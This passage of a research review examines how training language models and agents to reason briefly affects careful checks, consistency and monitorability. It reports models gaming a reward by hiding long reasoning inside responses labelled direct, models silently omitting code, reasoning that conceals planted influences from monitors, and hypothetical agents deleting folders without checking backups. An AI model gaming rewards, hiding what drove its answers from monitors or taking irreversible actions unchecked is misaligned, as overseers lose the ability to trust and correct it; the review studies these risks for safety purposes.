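| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 60.2% | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 75.8% | 79.0% | 76.2% |

The smallest model became much worse at recognising an unanswerable question, while the largest became slightly better. Adding the instruction "Be concise." to the smallest model's prompt, with no extra training, lowered its score only to 48.8%, so the instruction did far less damage than training for brevity. The three models differ in more than size, so it is risky to infer a trend from them. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the harm depends strongly on how developers shorten the reasoning, and they found different patterns for other behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

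### Cruder methods and missing code

In early 2026, two researchers spent about two weeks on an informal project studying how a model saves tokens, which accuracy scores don't show. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps on roughly 2,400 mathematics problems. They used the rule from Arora and Zanette, which reduces the reward for long answers only when they are correct, and set its weight α to 0.4. The model's accuracy on a recent mathematics competition held steady throughout training.

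The researchers then gave both models a text of about 2,500 tokens containing one misspelling, "independant", and asked them to count the spelling errors. The original model was right 94 times in 100, because it went through the text word by word. The model trained to reason briefly was right 84 times in 100. In eight of its 16 failures, it had judged each paragraph as a whole and reported no errors. The other eight failures are close to the original model's six, so judging whole paragraphs accounts for most of the drop.

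The trained model chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had changed its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told the model to go step by step, it returned to checking each word, which shows that it could still do the careful version but no longer chose it by default. If agents behave the same way, this would favour the explanation that the model never considers how much care a step needs, though a spelling check has almost no stakes.

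The result is also fragile because it comes from one text with one error, and the gap is a little over two standard errors. The researchers compared the trained model with the original rather than with a model given the same mathematics training without a length penalty, so that training itself may have caused some of the decline.

Their second case does have that comparison. They gave three versions of Qwen3-4B a class, a block of code that groups several functions called methods. The models had to turn one method into a separate function, update whatever used it, and return all the code. The most heavily penalised version did much worse on two of these tasks. It wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been, but then often stopped, leaving out every later method.

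The model left out only methods that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model wrote it out and its performance recovered fully. They call this mild laziness, in which the model makes every change that matters and skips only the copying. A simpler description is that the model stops after its last edit. Either way, the omissions were not random, which counts against the fear that a length penalty makes a model careless about everything at once.

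Whether the omission is harmless depends on how the output is used. A programmer who reads it will see that the rest of the class is missing and keep the old code. If an agent overwrites the original file with the same output, it deletes the missing methods. The model leaves out code in both cases, and its mathematics training does not teach it to distinguish them. A second language model checked the reasoning for signs of a decision to leave code out and found none.

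The researchers found more shortcuts with the length penalty, but nothing they considered critically bad. On 100 ordinary chat requests graded by another model, the rates of invented facts, confused answers, rude tone and too much or too little detail were very similar with and without the penalty. Their conclusion seems fair for a chat assistant whose user reads each answer, but it is less informative about an agent whose output takes effect immediately.

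### Rules that the model follows less reliably

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a different side effect, in tasks where the model makes a decision about a person or a dilemma. Most of the tasks describe someone, such as a patient or a bank customer, and ask for a prediction. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's reasoning in one case helps an observer predict its decision in a similar one. They showed other language models the first case and the decision, with or without the reasoning, and asked them to guess the second decision. The score is

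(accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

The score measures the share of observers' errors that reading the model's reasoning removes. For the original Olmo3-7B, reading the reasoning raised observers' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, a score of 38%. Training for brevity lowered the score significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and setting. In 8 of those 11, more than half of the loss came from the model answering less consistently, which no explanation could have let an observer predict, rather than from the reasoning itself. Consistency was measured by asking each question ten times and counting how often the model gave its most common answer.

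The effect was largest on a task about diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B followed a simple rule, answering yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients, and about a quarter for patients with normal glucose. It still named glucose as the main risk factor in its reasoning, but its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%.

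An agent that changed in this way might keep writing that it should never delete a folder without a backup, yet still delete one without a backup in some fraction of attempts. Someone who checked its stated rule would find nothing wrong. This extrapolates from a yes-or-no medical question, but the theory in the previous section doesn't quite cover such a failure. In that theory, the agent skips the check because the penalty exceeds the benefit, whereas here the model states the right consideration and sometimes fails to act on it.

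The diabetes case deserves much less weight, though, because L1 training damaged this model so broadly that no developer would knowingly release it. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 71% on MATH-500 and from 81% to 69% on MMLU-Redux. It also barely learned to follow the length targets, writing an average of 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000.

Qwen3-4B under the group-relative rule is a less dramatic but more worrying case, because a developer who tested only for correct answers would probably have approved it. Its mathematics accuracy was 90%, one point above the original model's, and its general-knowledge accuracy fell only from 87% to 85%. On the decision tasks, however, consistency fell from 89.1% to 84.9%, and the score for helping observers fell from 32.7% to 23.0%.

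The same rule had no such effect on Qwen3-8B. Its reasoning on the decision tasks became 65% shorter, while its consistency stayed at 90.9% and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune also shortened reasoning, by 42% on Qwen3-8B and 29% on Olmo3-7B, without lowering either model's score. L1 improved consistency on some tasks. Qwen3-4B's consistency rose from 74.7% to between 83% and 85% on predictions about bank customers, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 84.2% to between 90% and 95% on predictions of breast cancer recurrence.

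Across all 15 combinations, the change in score correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and less strongly with the change in length (0.46). Shorter reasoning therefore does not by itself make a model erratic. The effect depends heavily on the combination of model, rule and task, so a developer who tests one kind of decision learns little about the next. A model can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, for example by adopting a cruder rule, and these scores would count that as an improvement.

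### Stopping before an answer has settled

A model that stops reasoning too soon may give scattered answers because it has not yet settled on one. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota measured this directly in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). They trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion weights under length penalties of different strengths, producing versions that differed mainly in how much they wrote. They tested all three models on mathematics and one on programming as well.

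Accuracy usually rose with length up to an intermediate point, then levelled off or declined. A moderate length penalty improved results on problems from a 2024 competition. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of them, using about 6,600 tokens per problem, while the version without a penalty solved 19.5%, using over 12,000.

To explain the peak, Nohara and colleagues drew 16 or 64 answers to each problem and checked whether the most common answer was right and how many of the others differed from it. The most common answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning got longer, but individual answers often differed from it at both extremes of length. When models wrote a great deal, the answer they departed from was usually right. Models that wrote little had not yet settled on a dominant answer, and their most common one was wrong more often. This pattern at the short end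 appeared in three of the four main comparisons, the exception being Qwen3-4B-Base. Heavily penalised models still did worse when every model had the same amount of computing time, so a shortage of training does not explain their weakness.

Variation between samples matters more for agents than for mathematics. Someone solving a math problem can sample 64 answers and keep the most common one, but an agent deletes a folder based on a single sample. If 99 out of 100 samples give the right action, the most common action is always right, but an agent that makes 100 such deletions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong.

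The best length also depended on the task. On the 2025 competition, the hardest test, accuracy kept rising up to the longest reasoning for two of the three models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for one and from 27.4% to 35.6% for the other. A penalty that suits the average problem was too strong there. One rule in the experiment is meant to correct for this by multiplying the penalty per token by the model's success rate on the problem. That protects hard problems, but an agent would face almost the full penalty for thinking about an easy deletion.

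*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) studied distillation, in which a model learns by imitating another model's reasoning, here in shortened form. Accuracy stayed at least 90% as high as the original over a wide range of shortening, then collapsed when the reasoning was cut past a threshold. Accuracy was more fragile on mathematics than on general questions. Distillation involves no reward, so a length penalty may have different effects. If the effects are similar, accuracy on one uncommon kind of step could collapse while the average over many tasks stays flat.

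### Whether short reasoning still reveals what drove the answer

A skipped check would be less dangerous if a person or a monitoring program could spot it by reading the agent's reasoning. That depends on whether models trained to be brief still write down what influenced them, which researchers disagree about. Most of their experiments introduce a misleading influence, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C, and then test whether the model mentions it in its reasoning.

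Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made models disclose such hints less often, but the two researchers who ran the spelling test found the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from how they defined disclosure. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words like "Stanford" and "professor". The other two had a language model judge whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and they looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer. If a model mentions the professor and then says it must work the problem out itself, that counts as disclosure under the first definition but not the second.

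The two researchers also applied both measures to Arora and Zanette's own models. When they counted mentions, they reproduced the published results for all but one version. When they counted admitted reliance, disclosure rose as the penalty got stronger. Both findings can be right, because length penalties may reduce passing mentions of a hint while increasing admissions that the hint decided the answer. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the rates a good deal.

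The researchers could not explain the increase. Part of it might have arisen because the trained model gave more short answers of the kind in which the original model was already candid. But after they adjusted for length, about 59% of the increase remained in the most heavily penalised model. When they asked models afterwards whether a hint had been a significant factor, the penalised model was also more likely to admit it when its reasoning had mentioned the hint.

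Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a stricter measure, adapted from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and says whether the planted influence affected the answer. In its basic form, the score is

share of influenced answers that the monitor flags × share of uninfluenced answers that it clears.

A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25. The second factor stops a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything, which a plain count of admissions doesn't prevent.

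| Experiment | What counts as disclosure | Effect of shorter reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | A keyword from the hint appears | Less disclosure |
| The two researchers | The reasoning relies on the hint | More disclosure |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, user's opinions | A monitor detects the influence | Score fell by 0.08 at most |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues, medical questions | A monitor detects the influence | Usually fell by 0.1 or less, but by over 0.2 at the shortest target |

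With opinions, the influence was information about the user's beliefs, which models kept mentioning even when their reasoning was 70% shorter than the original. With medical questions, the influence was a sentence such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer, and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 at the 512-token target.

After training, the models' reasoning hid the influence in two ways. Sometimes it didn't mention the planted sentence. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the sentence in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. In other cases, the reasoning presented the sentence as agreeing with a conclusion supposedly reached on medical grounds. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% for Qwen3-4B. Training also sometimes made models easier to mislead. A false statement about what doctors most often diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's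 chance of giving the suggested answer by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 points after training with the group-relative rule.

Differences in the amount of compression help reconcile these results. At the strongest compression, the two researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length. In the mathematics results above, the group-relative rule shortened a related model's reasoning by a similar proportion, and models under that rule mostly lost little on the medical questions. The 512-token target cut the same model's mathematics reasoning by 92%. At that target, all three models had lost at least 20 points of accuracy on MATH-500, so disclosure broke down most clearly in models that had already become much worse at mathematics. Output length as a share of the original predicted the loss better than absolute length did. Olmo3-7B at the shortest target wrote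 more than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect reasoning to become harder to monitor. Their main evidence on length comes from running the same models at different effort levels, settings that change how much a model thinks without retraining it. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. This fits the medical results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training with a length penalty.

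Even a favourable answer to this dispute would offer only limited help when an agent fails to judge the stakes at all. Each of these tests involves an influence that changed the model's answer, so the model had something to mention. An agent that never considers whether a deletion is reversible has nothing to disclose, and its reasoning could be a complete and honest account of what it did consider. The missing code in the earlier experiment looks like a closer parallel, and there the monitor found no sign of the omission in the reasoning.

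A monitor would have to know that the step called for a check and notice that none took place. The record of actions may help more than the reasoning, because it shows whether the agent ever opened the folder. Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did best when they could read everything, including tool calls. They also improved detection by asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the model's new reasoning. If the agent had skipped a judgement, such a question might make it think about the stakes for the first time, which would be useful before the deletion but could be misleading afterwards.

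### Small models and recoverable mistakes

These experiments provide limited evidence about agents because they used small models, nearly all with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a test that gives agents long tasks with a hidden harmful goal added. In preliminary trials, even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete its tasks reliably enough to be evaluated. Most models that academic groups can afford to train are too weak for work in which a skipped check would matter.

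It is unclear whether these experiments overstate or understate the harm of training models to reason briefly. The results on unanswerable questions weakly suggest that larger models may cope better with shortening. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues and the two researchers all trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model frozen. A developer who trained for longer and changed the original weights too could alter the model's habits more.

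The training tasks were also mostly mathematics, where a wrong answer reduces the model's reward by one point and affects nobody else. None of the tests included an irreversible action. They can show that brevity carries over to unfamiliar tasks, sometimes along with cruder methods, but a model that treated a permanent deletion like a spelling check would have scored no worse on them.

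## Experiments on models and agents that learn when to think

An agent saves the most tokens at a step by not deliberating there. Several research groups now train models to choose which questions or steps to think about first and which to respond to directly. An agent that wrongly skips thinking could do more damage than one that reasons too briefly, because an agent that writes even one line of reasoning before a deletion might mention the missing backup. Nearly all of these experiments treat a question or step as needing no thought if the model usually gets the same result without thinking.

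### Choosing a mode with a single token

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin every answer with one of two control tokens, which commit it to either a short answer or long reasoning. They first taught the model both styles, using short and long answers to the same questions. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 1 − γ for a correct long answer and −1 for any wrong answer. The penalty for long reasoning, γ, is the same for 1,000 tokens as for 10,000.

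A little algebra shows when the fee is worth paying. Thinking raises the expected reward only if

(2 − γ) × (chance of success with thinking) > 2 × (chance of success without it).

With γ at 0.1, thinking stops being worthwhile once short answers are right more than 95% of the time, even if long reasoning never fails. The folder deletion in the earlier worked example succeeds 98% of the time without a check, so an agent maximizing this reward would never think before it.

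Under standard GRPO, training didn't reach this trade-off. Within 120 updates, the number of long responses fell below 10 out of the 1,024 sampled per update, and the model gave short answers to hard problems as well as easy ones. This is mode collapse, in which a model that can either think first or answer directly ends up always doing the same one.

Fang and colleagues trace the collapse to the way GRPO averages its learning signal over all the tokens in a response. The control token is a single token, so its share of the signal shrinks as the response gets longer. It gets about 1/500 of the signal in a 500-token answer and about 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token answer. If both answers are right and score equally well, the push towards short answers is 20 times as strong as the push towards thinking. The model can therefore learn to favour short answers even on problems where long reasoning succeeds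 more often.

Their remedy gives the control token a fixed weight of 1/1,000 regardless of answer length. The model at first chose long reasoning more often, then less often as its short answers improved. The final model reasoned at length on 13% of grade-school problems and on every problem from AIME 2024, a hard competition. It scored 27.3% on AIME, compared with 28.0% for the original model, and its average output fell from 18,063 tokens to 7,099. On the mid-level MATH-500 problems, accuracy fell more, from 86.1% to 81.8%. A much larger weight of 0.5 made the model settle too early on when to reason at length, before its short answers had improved on problems where they might eventually have worked.

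An agent trained with the faulty averaging could learn to skip thinking at every step, even where its reward favours thinking. Developers would probably notice, since it would also skip thinking on difficult work. Ordinary tests are less likely to reveal problems with the corrected version, because it skips thinking mainly where the model already does well.

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, write that principle directly into the reward. A reference model first attempts each problem several times, to measure its success rate and average length. During training, a right answer earns a bonus. A direct answer gets the whole bonus, and a reasoned one gets roughly the fraction

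exp(−0.9 × success rate × tokens written ÷ reference model's average tokens).

A reasoned answer of the reference model's average length keeps 41% of the bonus on a problem the reference model always solves, and 91% on a problem it solves one time in ten. The formula measures difficulty, not stakes, so the model has close to the full incentive to skip thinking before an easy deletion.

The results are better than that incentive might suggest. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one right answer in three attempts rose from 46% to 56%, while average output fell by 28%. On GSM-Plus, a set of school problems, the same measure rose from 79.4% to 85.7%, and output rose from 590 tokens to 1,052. The pressure against thinking is strongest on easy problems, yet the model wrote more on this relatively easy set. Training can evidently preserve or add reasoning where reasoning improves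 the score enough.

### Thinking inside answers that count as direct

A model can also receive the bonus for not thinking while still thinking. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined AutoThink, an earlier method that classes a response as direct if it starts by closing the block reserved for reasoning. On AIME 2024, the direct responses of AutoThink's first-stage model averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses. In one example, the model closes the block, reasons at length with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then closes the block a second time.

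The reward strongly encourages this. A right answer earns 2 if the response counts as direct and 1 if it counts as thinking, while a wrong answer earns −1 if direct and 0 if thinking. A direct response therefore has the higher expected reward whenever it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, even if thinking would always succeed. The model can expect the highest reward when it reasons at length in a response that still counts as direct. When Gan and colleagues trained a model with this reward, thinking words appeared in 3.9% of its direct responses after 100 steps, 17.9% after 300 and 94.2% after 500.

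They fixed most of the problem by setting a length limit for direct responses to each question. The limit is twice the average length of the write-up that follows the reasoning in the model's thinking responses, and a direct response that exceeds it earns a reward of −2. Thinking words then stayed below 8% at all three checkpoints. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose from the original model's 37.0% to 41.0%, and average output fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. AutoThink's later training stages also reduced the disguised thinking, though less completely.

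For agents, the disguised thinking is partly reassuring, because useful reasoning survived training with a reward meant to remove it. But it survived only because the bonus depends on a label, whereas a penalty on every token would apply to a check wherever the agent writes it. An agent that appears to skip thinking at most steps may also be deliberating in its visible messages, so measuring how much it deliberates requires counting all the text before the action.

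Larger models may skip thinking more often. With the same method, a model with 1.5 billion weights answered directly on 11% of problems in Minerva, one of the five benchmarks, and one with 7 billion did so on 58%. That is sensible for mathematics, where the larger model needs to reason less. An agent that improves in the same way would classify more of its steps as routine, including deletions and payments that it nearly always gets right.

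### Thinking returns when tokens are free

A reward for correct answers can by itself push a model towards thinking. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. These models have a thinking mode and a direct mode, and an empty reasoning block in the prompt selects direct mode. Zhu and colleagues trained them only in direct mode, with a reward that depended on the final answer and not on length.

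The models gradually went back to thinking. The largest model's accuracy on competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, its average response length from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its use of expressions such as "wait" or "let me check" from 1.3 to 13 per response. Before any of this training, the same model solved 74% of these problems in thinking mode, so it may have been recovering an old skill rather than learning a new one.

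To test this, Zhu and colleagues intervened on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They identified a small set of directions in those activations that separates the original model's two modes. They then replaced that part of the trained model's activations with the original model's values as the trained model wrote. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy, whereas replacing a control set of the same size removed 22%. Putting the trained model's values into the original model gave it half of the gain. These results come from only 90 problems with two attempts each, but the contrast with the control is large, and the responses changed as expected, with expressions of doubt falling from 13 to 3.9 when the researchers removed the thinking component.

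The researchers also found a likely cause. Among responses to the same question, correct ones resembled thinking mode slightly more than incorrect ones. GRPO makes correct responses more probable, so it also makes thinking more probable. One training update computed from these comparisons moved the model's activations towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the scores within each group, the update moved the activations slightly away from thinking mode.

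When a model is trained with a length penalty, the reward for success and the penalty on tokens push in opposite directions. The reward for success has an effect only when some responses in a group succeed and others fail, which seldom happens with a deletion that nearly always goes right.

The study also suggests that a model can keep its ability to deliberate while rarely using it. If so, a check that the model has stopped making would be easier to restore, by a prompt or further training. But Zhu and colleagues started from a released model with an intact thinking mode, so they did not test how much of that ability remains after long training with a length penalty.

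### Choosing at every step

An agent must decide whether to think at each step of a task, but its reward usually arrives only at the end. Training therefore needs a way to identify which steps needed thought, and four research groups have each proposed a different one.

**CogRouter uses confidence.** In *Think Fast and Slow*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a balanced mix of examples to teach an agent with 7 billion weights four levels of thinking, from responding immediately to comparing several actions and their likely consequences. During standard GRPO training, the agent then drifted towards the deepest level at every step, even simple ones such as walking through a door it had just opened. This result runs against the worry that agents will learn to treat high-stakes steps as routine.

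The reward in that experiment depended on success and correct formatting, so thinking carried no penalty. GRPO also reinforces needless planning along with useful planning whenever a run succeeds. Together with the results of Zhu and colleagues, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not make agents careless by default. An agent needs an added pressure, such as a penalty on tokens, before it learns to think less.

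Yang and colleagues train their system, CogRouter, without penalizing tokens. For each step of a successful run, the model generates thinking at all four levels while the researchers hold the action fixed. They measure how probable the action is after each version and give most of the credit to the level that makes it most probable. They don't make this comparison for failed runs. CogRouter still uses 62% fewer tokens than GRPO.

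Confidence is a questionable guide to a risky step. A check that raises a legitimate doubt about deleting a folder makes the deletion less probable. If the deletion is in fact fine, the method gives that check less credit than thinking that raised no doubt. The method also divides the confidence scores by their spread, which can magnify trivial differences. Suppose the average log-probability of a deletion command (0 means certainty) is −0.010 after an immediate response and −0.011, −0.012 and −0.013 after the deeper levels. The agent is about 99% sure of each token in all four cases. With the method's sharpness setting at 1, the immediate response still gets 61% of the credit and the deepest level gets 4%. An equally small difference in the other direction would favour deep thinking, so the choice of level for habitual actions may be close to arbitrary.

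In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) leave the agent unchanged and train a small second model, called a router, to set its effort to low, medium or high before each step. To create training examples, they run the agent at high effort and keep the successful trajectory with the fewest steps. For each step in that trajectory, they sample three responses at each effort level and label the step with the lowest level at which at least two of the three reproduce the original action. Always using low effort cut one agent's success by nearly 20%, so the router has to identify the steps that need more effort.

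Two details of this procedure could make risky steps look routine. First, the majority test tolerates frequent mistakes. If low effort picks the right folder 80% of the time, it passes a two-out-of-three test about 90% of the time. Second, choosing the shortest successful run favours runs without checks. If one run opens the folder before deleting it and another deletes it without looking, and both succeed, the second becomes the example to imitate. Yang and colleagues choose short runs because extra steps raise the cost and obscure the minimum effort the task needs, which is reasonable as long as the extra steps are detours. A later stage of reinforcement learning gives 5 points for success and deducts points for effort only when the task succeeds, which protects against mistakes that the checker catches.

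*AdaptR1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching for several linked facts. At each opportunity to reason, the agent can skip by writing a fixed phrase. If the final answer scores at least 0.6 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answer, each skip adds a bonus, up to a fifth of the answer's score. The bonus does not depend on whether the skipped step needed thought.

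The agent averaged exactly 10.00 thinking tokens on three of the six question sets and 10.52 on a fourth. Identical averages on such different questions suggest that it wrote the skip phrase at almost every opportunity, which would be mode collapse again. Answer quality still rose on all four sets, by about a point or less. On Musique, where the agent wrote the skip phrase at about half of its opportunities, quality rose by five points. Each set had only 128 test questions, so the small differences mean little.

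Wang and colleagues conclude that needless thinking occurs mostly in the early planning stage. However, their main setting weights skipping thought at the first step nine times as heavily as skipping it at a later step, which may explain part of the pattern. An agent with more dangerous tools that skips thinking at the first step might miss a chance to notice that the task involves something irreversible.

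In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, removed all the reasoning after a chosen step, and asked the model to produce the later actions again. Some of the remaining reasoning supported only the next action, but some supported several, so an agent that has made a plan need not restate it at every step. Their method, RACE, identifies reasoning that a run can do without and trains the agent to omit it.

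The table gives each method's main result. The savings are not comparable across rows, because the baselines and tasks differ.

| Method | Tasks | Baseline | Tokens saved | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRouter | Simulated household jobs and science experiments | The same kind of agent trained with GRPO | 62% | 14 points higher, at 82.3% |
| ARES | Tool use; also research and web tasks | High effort at every step | 52.7% on tool use | Slightly higher on tool use |
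| AdaptR1 | Questions that need several searches | A search agent, Graph-R1, without the skip bonus | 69.7% | Answer score up from 59.3 to 60.7 |
| RACE | Science experiments, shopping, apps and search | Standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 32% to 80% | Comparable |

These impressive results count against any claim that less deliberation must make agents worse. On most of these steps, the extra thinking apparently had no benefit that the benchmarks could measure.

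One possible exception is AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email and payments. The RACE agent completed 65.1% of tasks with 1,900 reasoning tokens per task, while an agent trained with AdaptThink, another method that encourages skipping reasoning, completed 68.7% with 2,381 tokens. One comparison between two training methods can't establish that the extra reasoning caused the higher completion rate, but AppWorld is the test set where mistakes most resemble those of a deployed assistant.

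### The removal test at a deletion

RACE defines a step that needs no thought more precisely than the other methods do. Cheng and colleagues start with a successful trajectory and calculate the average log-probability of the tokens in each recorded action, with all the reasoning in place. The procedure always keeps the reasoning at the first turn. From the second turn onwards, it works as follows:

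1. Remove the reasoning at one turn, leaving every action and observation unchanged.
2. Recalculate the log-probability of that turn's action and of every later action.
3. If none has fallen by more than a set threshold, make the removal permanent. Otherwise restore the reasoning.
4. Move to the next turn, using the trajectory as shortened so far.

The agent first learns to imitate the shortened trajectories. During reinforcement learning, the procedure runs again on the agent's own successful attempts. Training stops reinforcing the removable reasoning and directly teaches the agent to close its reasoning block immediately on the turns that contained it.

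Suppose one successful trajectory includes a logic puzzle and a deletion. The agent reasons about the puzzle, then writes the answer to a scratch file. Later it reasons about whether to delete a folder called "old_exports". It notes that there is no backup, the contents match the user's request and nothing else appears to use them, then deletes the folder. The table applies the test with invented log-probabilities and a threshold of 0.05, and assumes that later actions barely change.

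| Action | With its reasoning | Without it | Fall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the puzzle's answer to a scratch file | −0.05 | −1.25 | 1.20 | Keep the reasoning |
| Delete the folder | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.02 | Remove the reasoning |

Without its reasoning, the model would have to guess the puzzle's answer, so the recorded answer becomes unlikely. But it would still delete the folder, because people who ask for disk space usually want folders with names like that deleted. So the test keeps the thinking about the scratch file and removes the thinking about the backup. Because the test measures only whether an action stays likely without the reasoning, it would remove the reasoning behind a habitual action whatever the stakes. This is an inference from the formula, not a result that Cheng and colleagues report.

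Averaging over tokens could make the test even more lenient. Suppose the deletion command is 20 tokens long and only one of them determines which folder the agent deletes. If removing the reasoning lowers the probability of that token from 99% to 50%, its log-probability falls by 0.68. The average over the command falls by only 0.034, which is within the invented threshold, even though the agent would choose the wrong folder half the time. The test would catch this case if the threshold were stricter or the command shorter, so the size of the problem depends partly on these settings.

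The test protects reasoning that changes what the agent does. If the agent notices a client's only copy of a contract in the folder and leaves the folder alone, that decision would probably become unlikely without the reasoning, so the test would keep the reasoning. In effect, RACE estimates the value of computation after the fact, based on whether a particular piece of thinking affected the actions. But most checks find nothing, and each time that happens, the agent would be trained to skip the check.

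An agent might still learn to tell the cases apart. RACE removes only reasoning, so if an agent has learned to list a folder's contents before deleting it, its training examples would still include that step. The agent could then learn to think when the listing shows something unusual and to proceed directly otherwise, much as a careful person would. This would fail if the agent could spot the problem only by comparing the contents with something else, such as a request from 20 steps earlier.

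ARES has the same weakness, because an agent will usually repeat a habitual deletion even at low effort. CogRouter is less predictable, for the reasons above. AdaptR1's reward doesn't compare actions, so it doesn't penalize an agent for skipping a check when the final answer stays the same.

### How the rewards and benchmarks count harm

None of the four methods includes a term for irreversible harm in its reward. CogRouter multiplies two scores, each 1 or 0, for success and correct formatting. ARES combines success, effort and formatting, AdaptR1 combines answer quality and skipping, and RACE combines the ordinary task reward with its training signal for omitting reasoning. Ruining a folder could therefore lower these rewards only by making the task fail.

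Some benchmarks count harmful changes as failures. ARES determines success from the final state of the environment, so an agent that wrongly changes a record can lose the whole reward. AppWorld's tests check for unintended changes to other data as well as for the requested result, so an agent trained there has a reason to avoid collateral damage. But a checker that returns only success or failure scores all failures alike, however much harm they do.

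Mistakes in many of the other tasks do little harm. A wrong answer to a search question affects nothing else, and a failed science experiment in a text simulation is erased when the simulation restarts. The high success rates in those settings show that agents can safely omit much of their reasoning when mistakes are harmless, but not whether the same agents would resume deliberating when a mistake could do serious harm.

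### The missing direct test

None of these experiments trains agents with a per-token penalty and then measures how well they judge stakes, and no other published study appears to do so. The studies of agents vary how much the agent thinks, but they measure only overall success and don't separate steps by how much is at risk. CogRouter doesn't use a per-token penalty, so its reduction in tokens isn't evidence of what such a penalty would do.

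A direct test would start by training copies of one capable agent on the same tasks for the same number of updates, with the penalty per token set to zero for one copy and to several positive values for the others. Without the zero-penalty copy, researchers could not separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of further training.

The test tasks would need pairs of steps that are equally difficult but differ in stakes, such as deleting a folder that has a backup and deleting an identical folder that has none. If a per-token penalty reduces deliberation by the same proportion before both deletions, the agent is ignoring stakes when it saves tokens. If deliberation falls only before the deletion with a backup, the agent has learned to save tokens where a mistake can be undone, which would be strong evidence against the worry that length penalties teach agents to treat high-stakes steps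 as routine. The researchers should record tool-based checks as well as written reasoning, since an agent can open a folder without writing about why.

Experimenters would also have to ask the agent about the stakes. Asking can prompt the agent to consider the stakes, so some copies of each task should include the question just before the action, some should include it afterwards, and some should leave it out. The answers, together with what the agent does next, would help show whether it misjudges the stakes, never considers them, or knows them and goes ahead anyway.

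Because the mistakes are rare, such an experiment would have to be larger than a typical benchmark run, but not impractically large. Researchers would need about 530 attempts by each agent to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if wrong deletions rose from 0.2% to 2%. They would need far fewer attempts to detect differences in how often the agents check.

Until recently, the lack of capable small agents was an obstacle, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues had difficulty with long agent tasks as a result. This may be changing. RACE trained a model with 9 billion weights to complete almost two-thirds of AppWorld's tasks. Such a model is probably competent enough for a first version of this test, in a simulated office with files that the agent can permanently destroy.

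## Safety tests at different amounts of thinking

People who worry about skipped checks assume that agents behave more safely when they deliberate. Researchers can test this by running the same model with more or less thinking and counting its unsafe responses. Most of these tests use harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a crime, and in many of them the models were safer with less thinking. Tests on agents have given mixed results, and few measure whether an agent notices that its own action is dangerous.

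### Models often refuse more when they think less

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Sui and colleagues stopped five open reasoning models from thinking by closing the reasoning block before the models could write in it. They tested the models on plainly stated harmful requests from StrongReject and disguised ones from WildJailbreak. GPT-4o judged which responses were refusals.

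| Model | Plain requests refused, normal thinking | Plain, no thinking | Disguised requests refused, normal thinking | Disguised, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 37.3% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| OpenThinker-32B | 46.0% | 88.5% | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| s1.1-32B | 49.4% | 64.8% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.2% | 99.2% | 28.3% | 89.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.0% | 98.3% | 10.7% | 59.7% |

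Refusals rose in all ten comparisons, sometimes by a large amount. Shortening the reasoning had a much smaller effect. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with a summary, R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 31.0% of the disguised requests and QwQ-32B refused 11.6%, barely more than with normal thinking. A length penalty that shortens reasoning without eliminating it might therefore bring little of this benefit.

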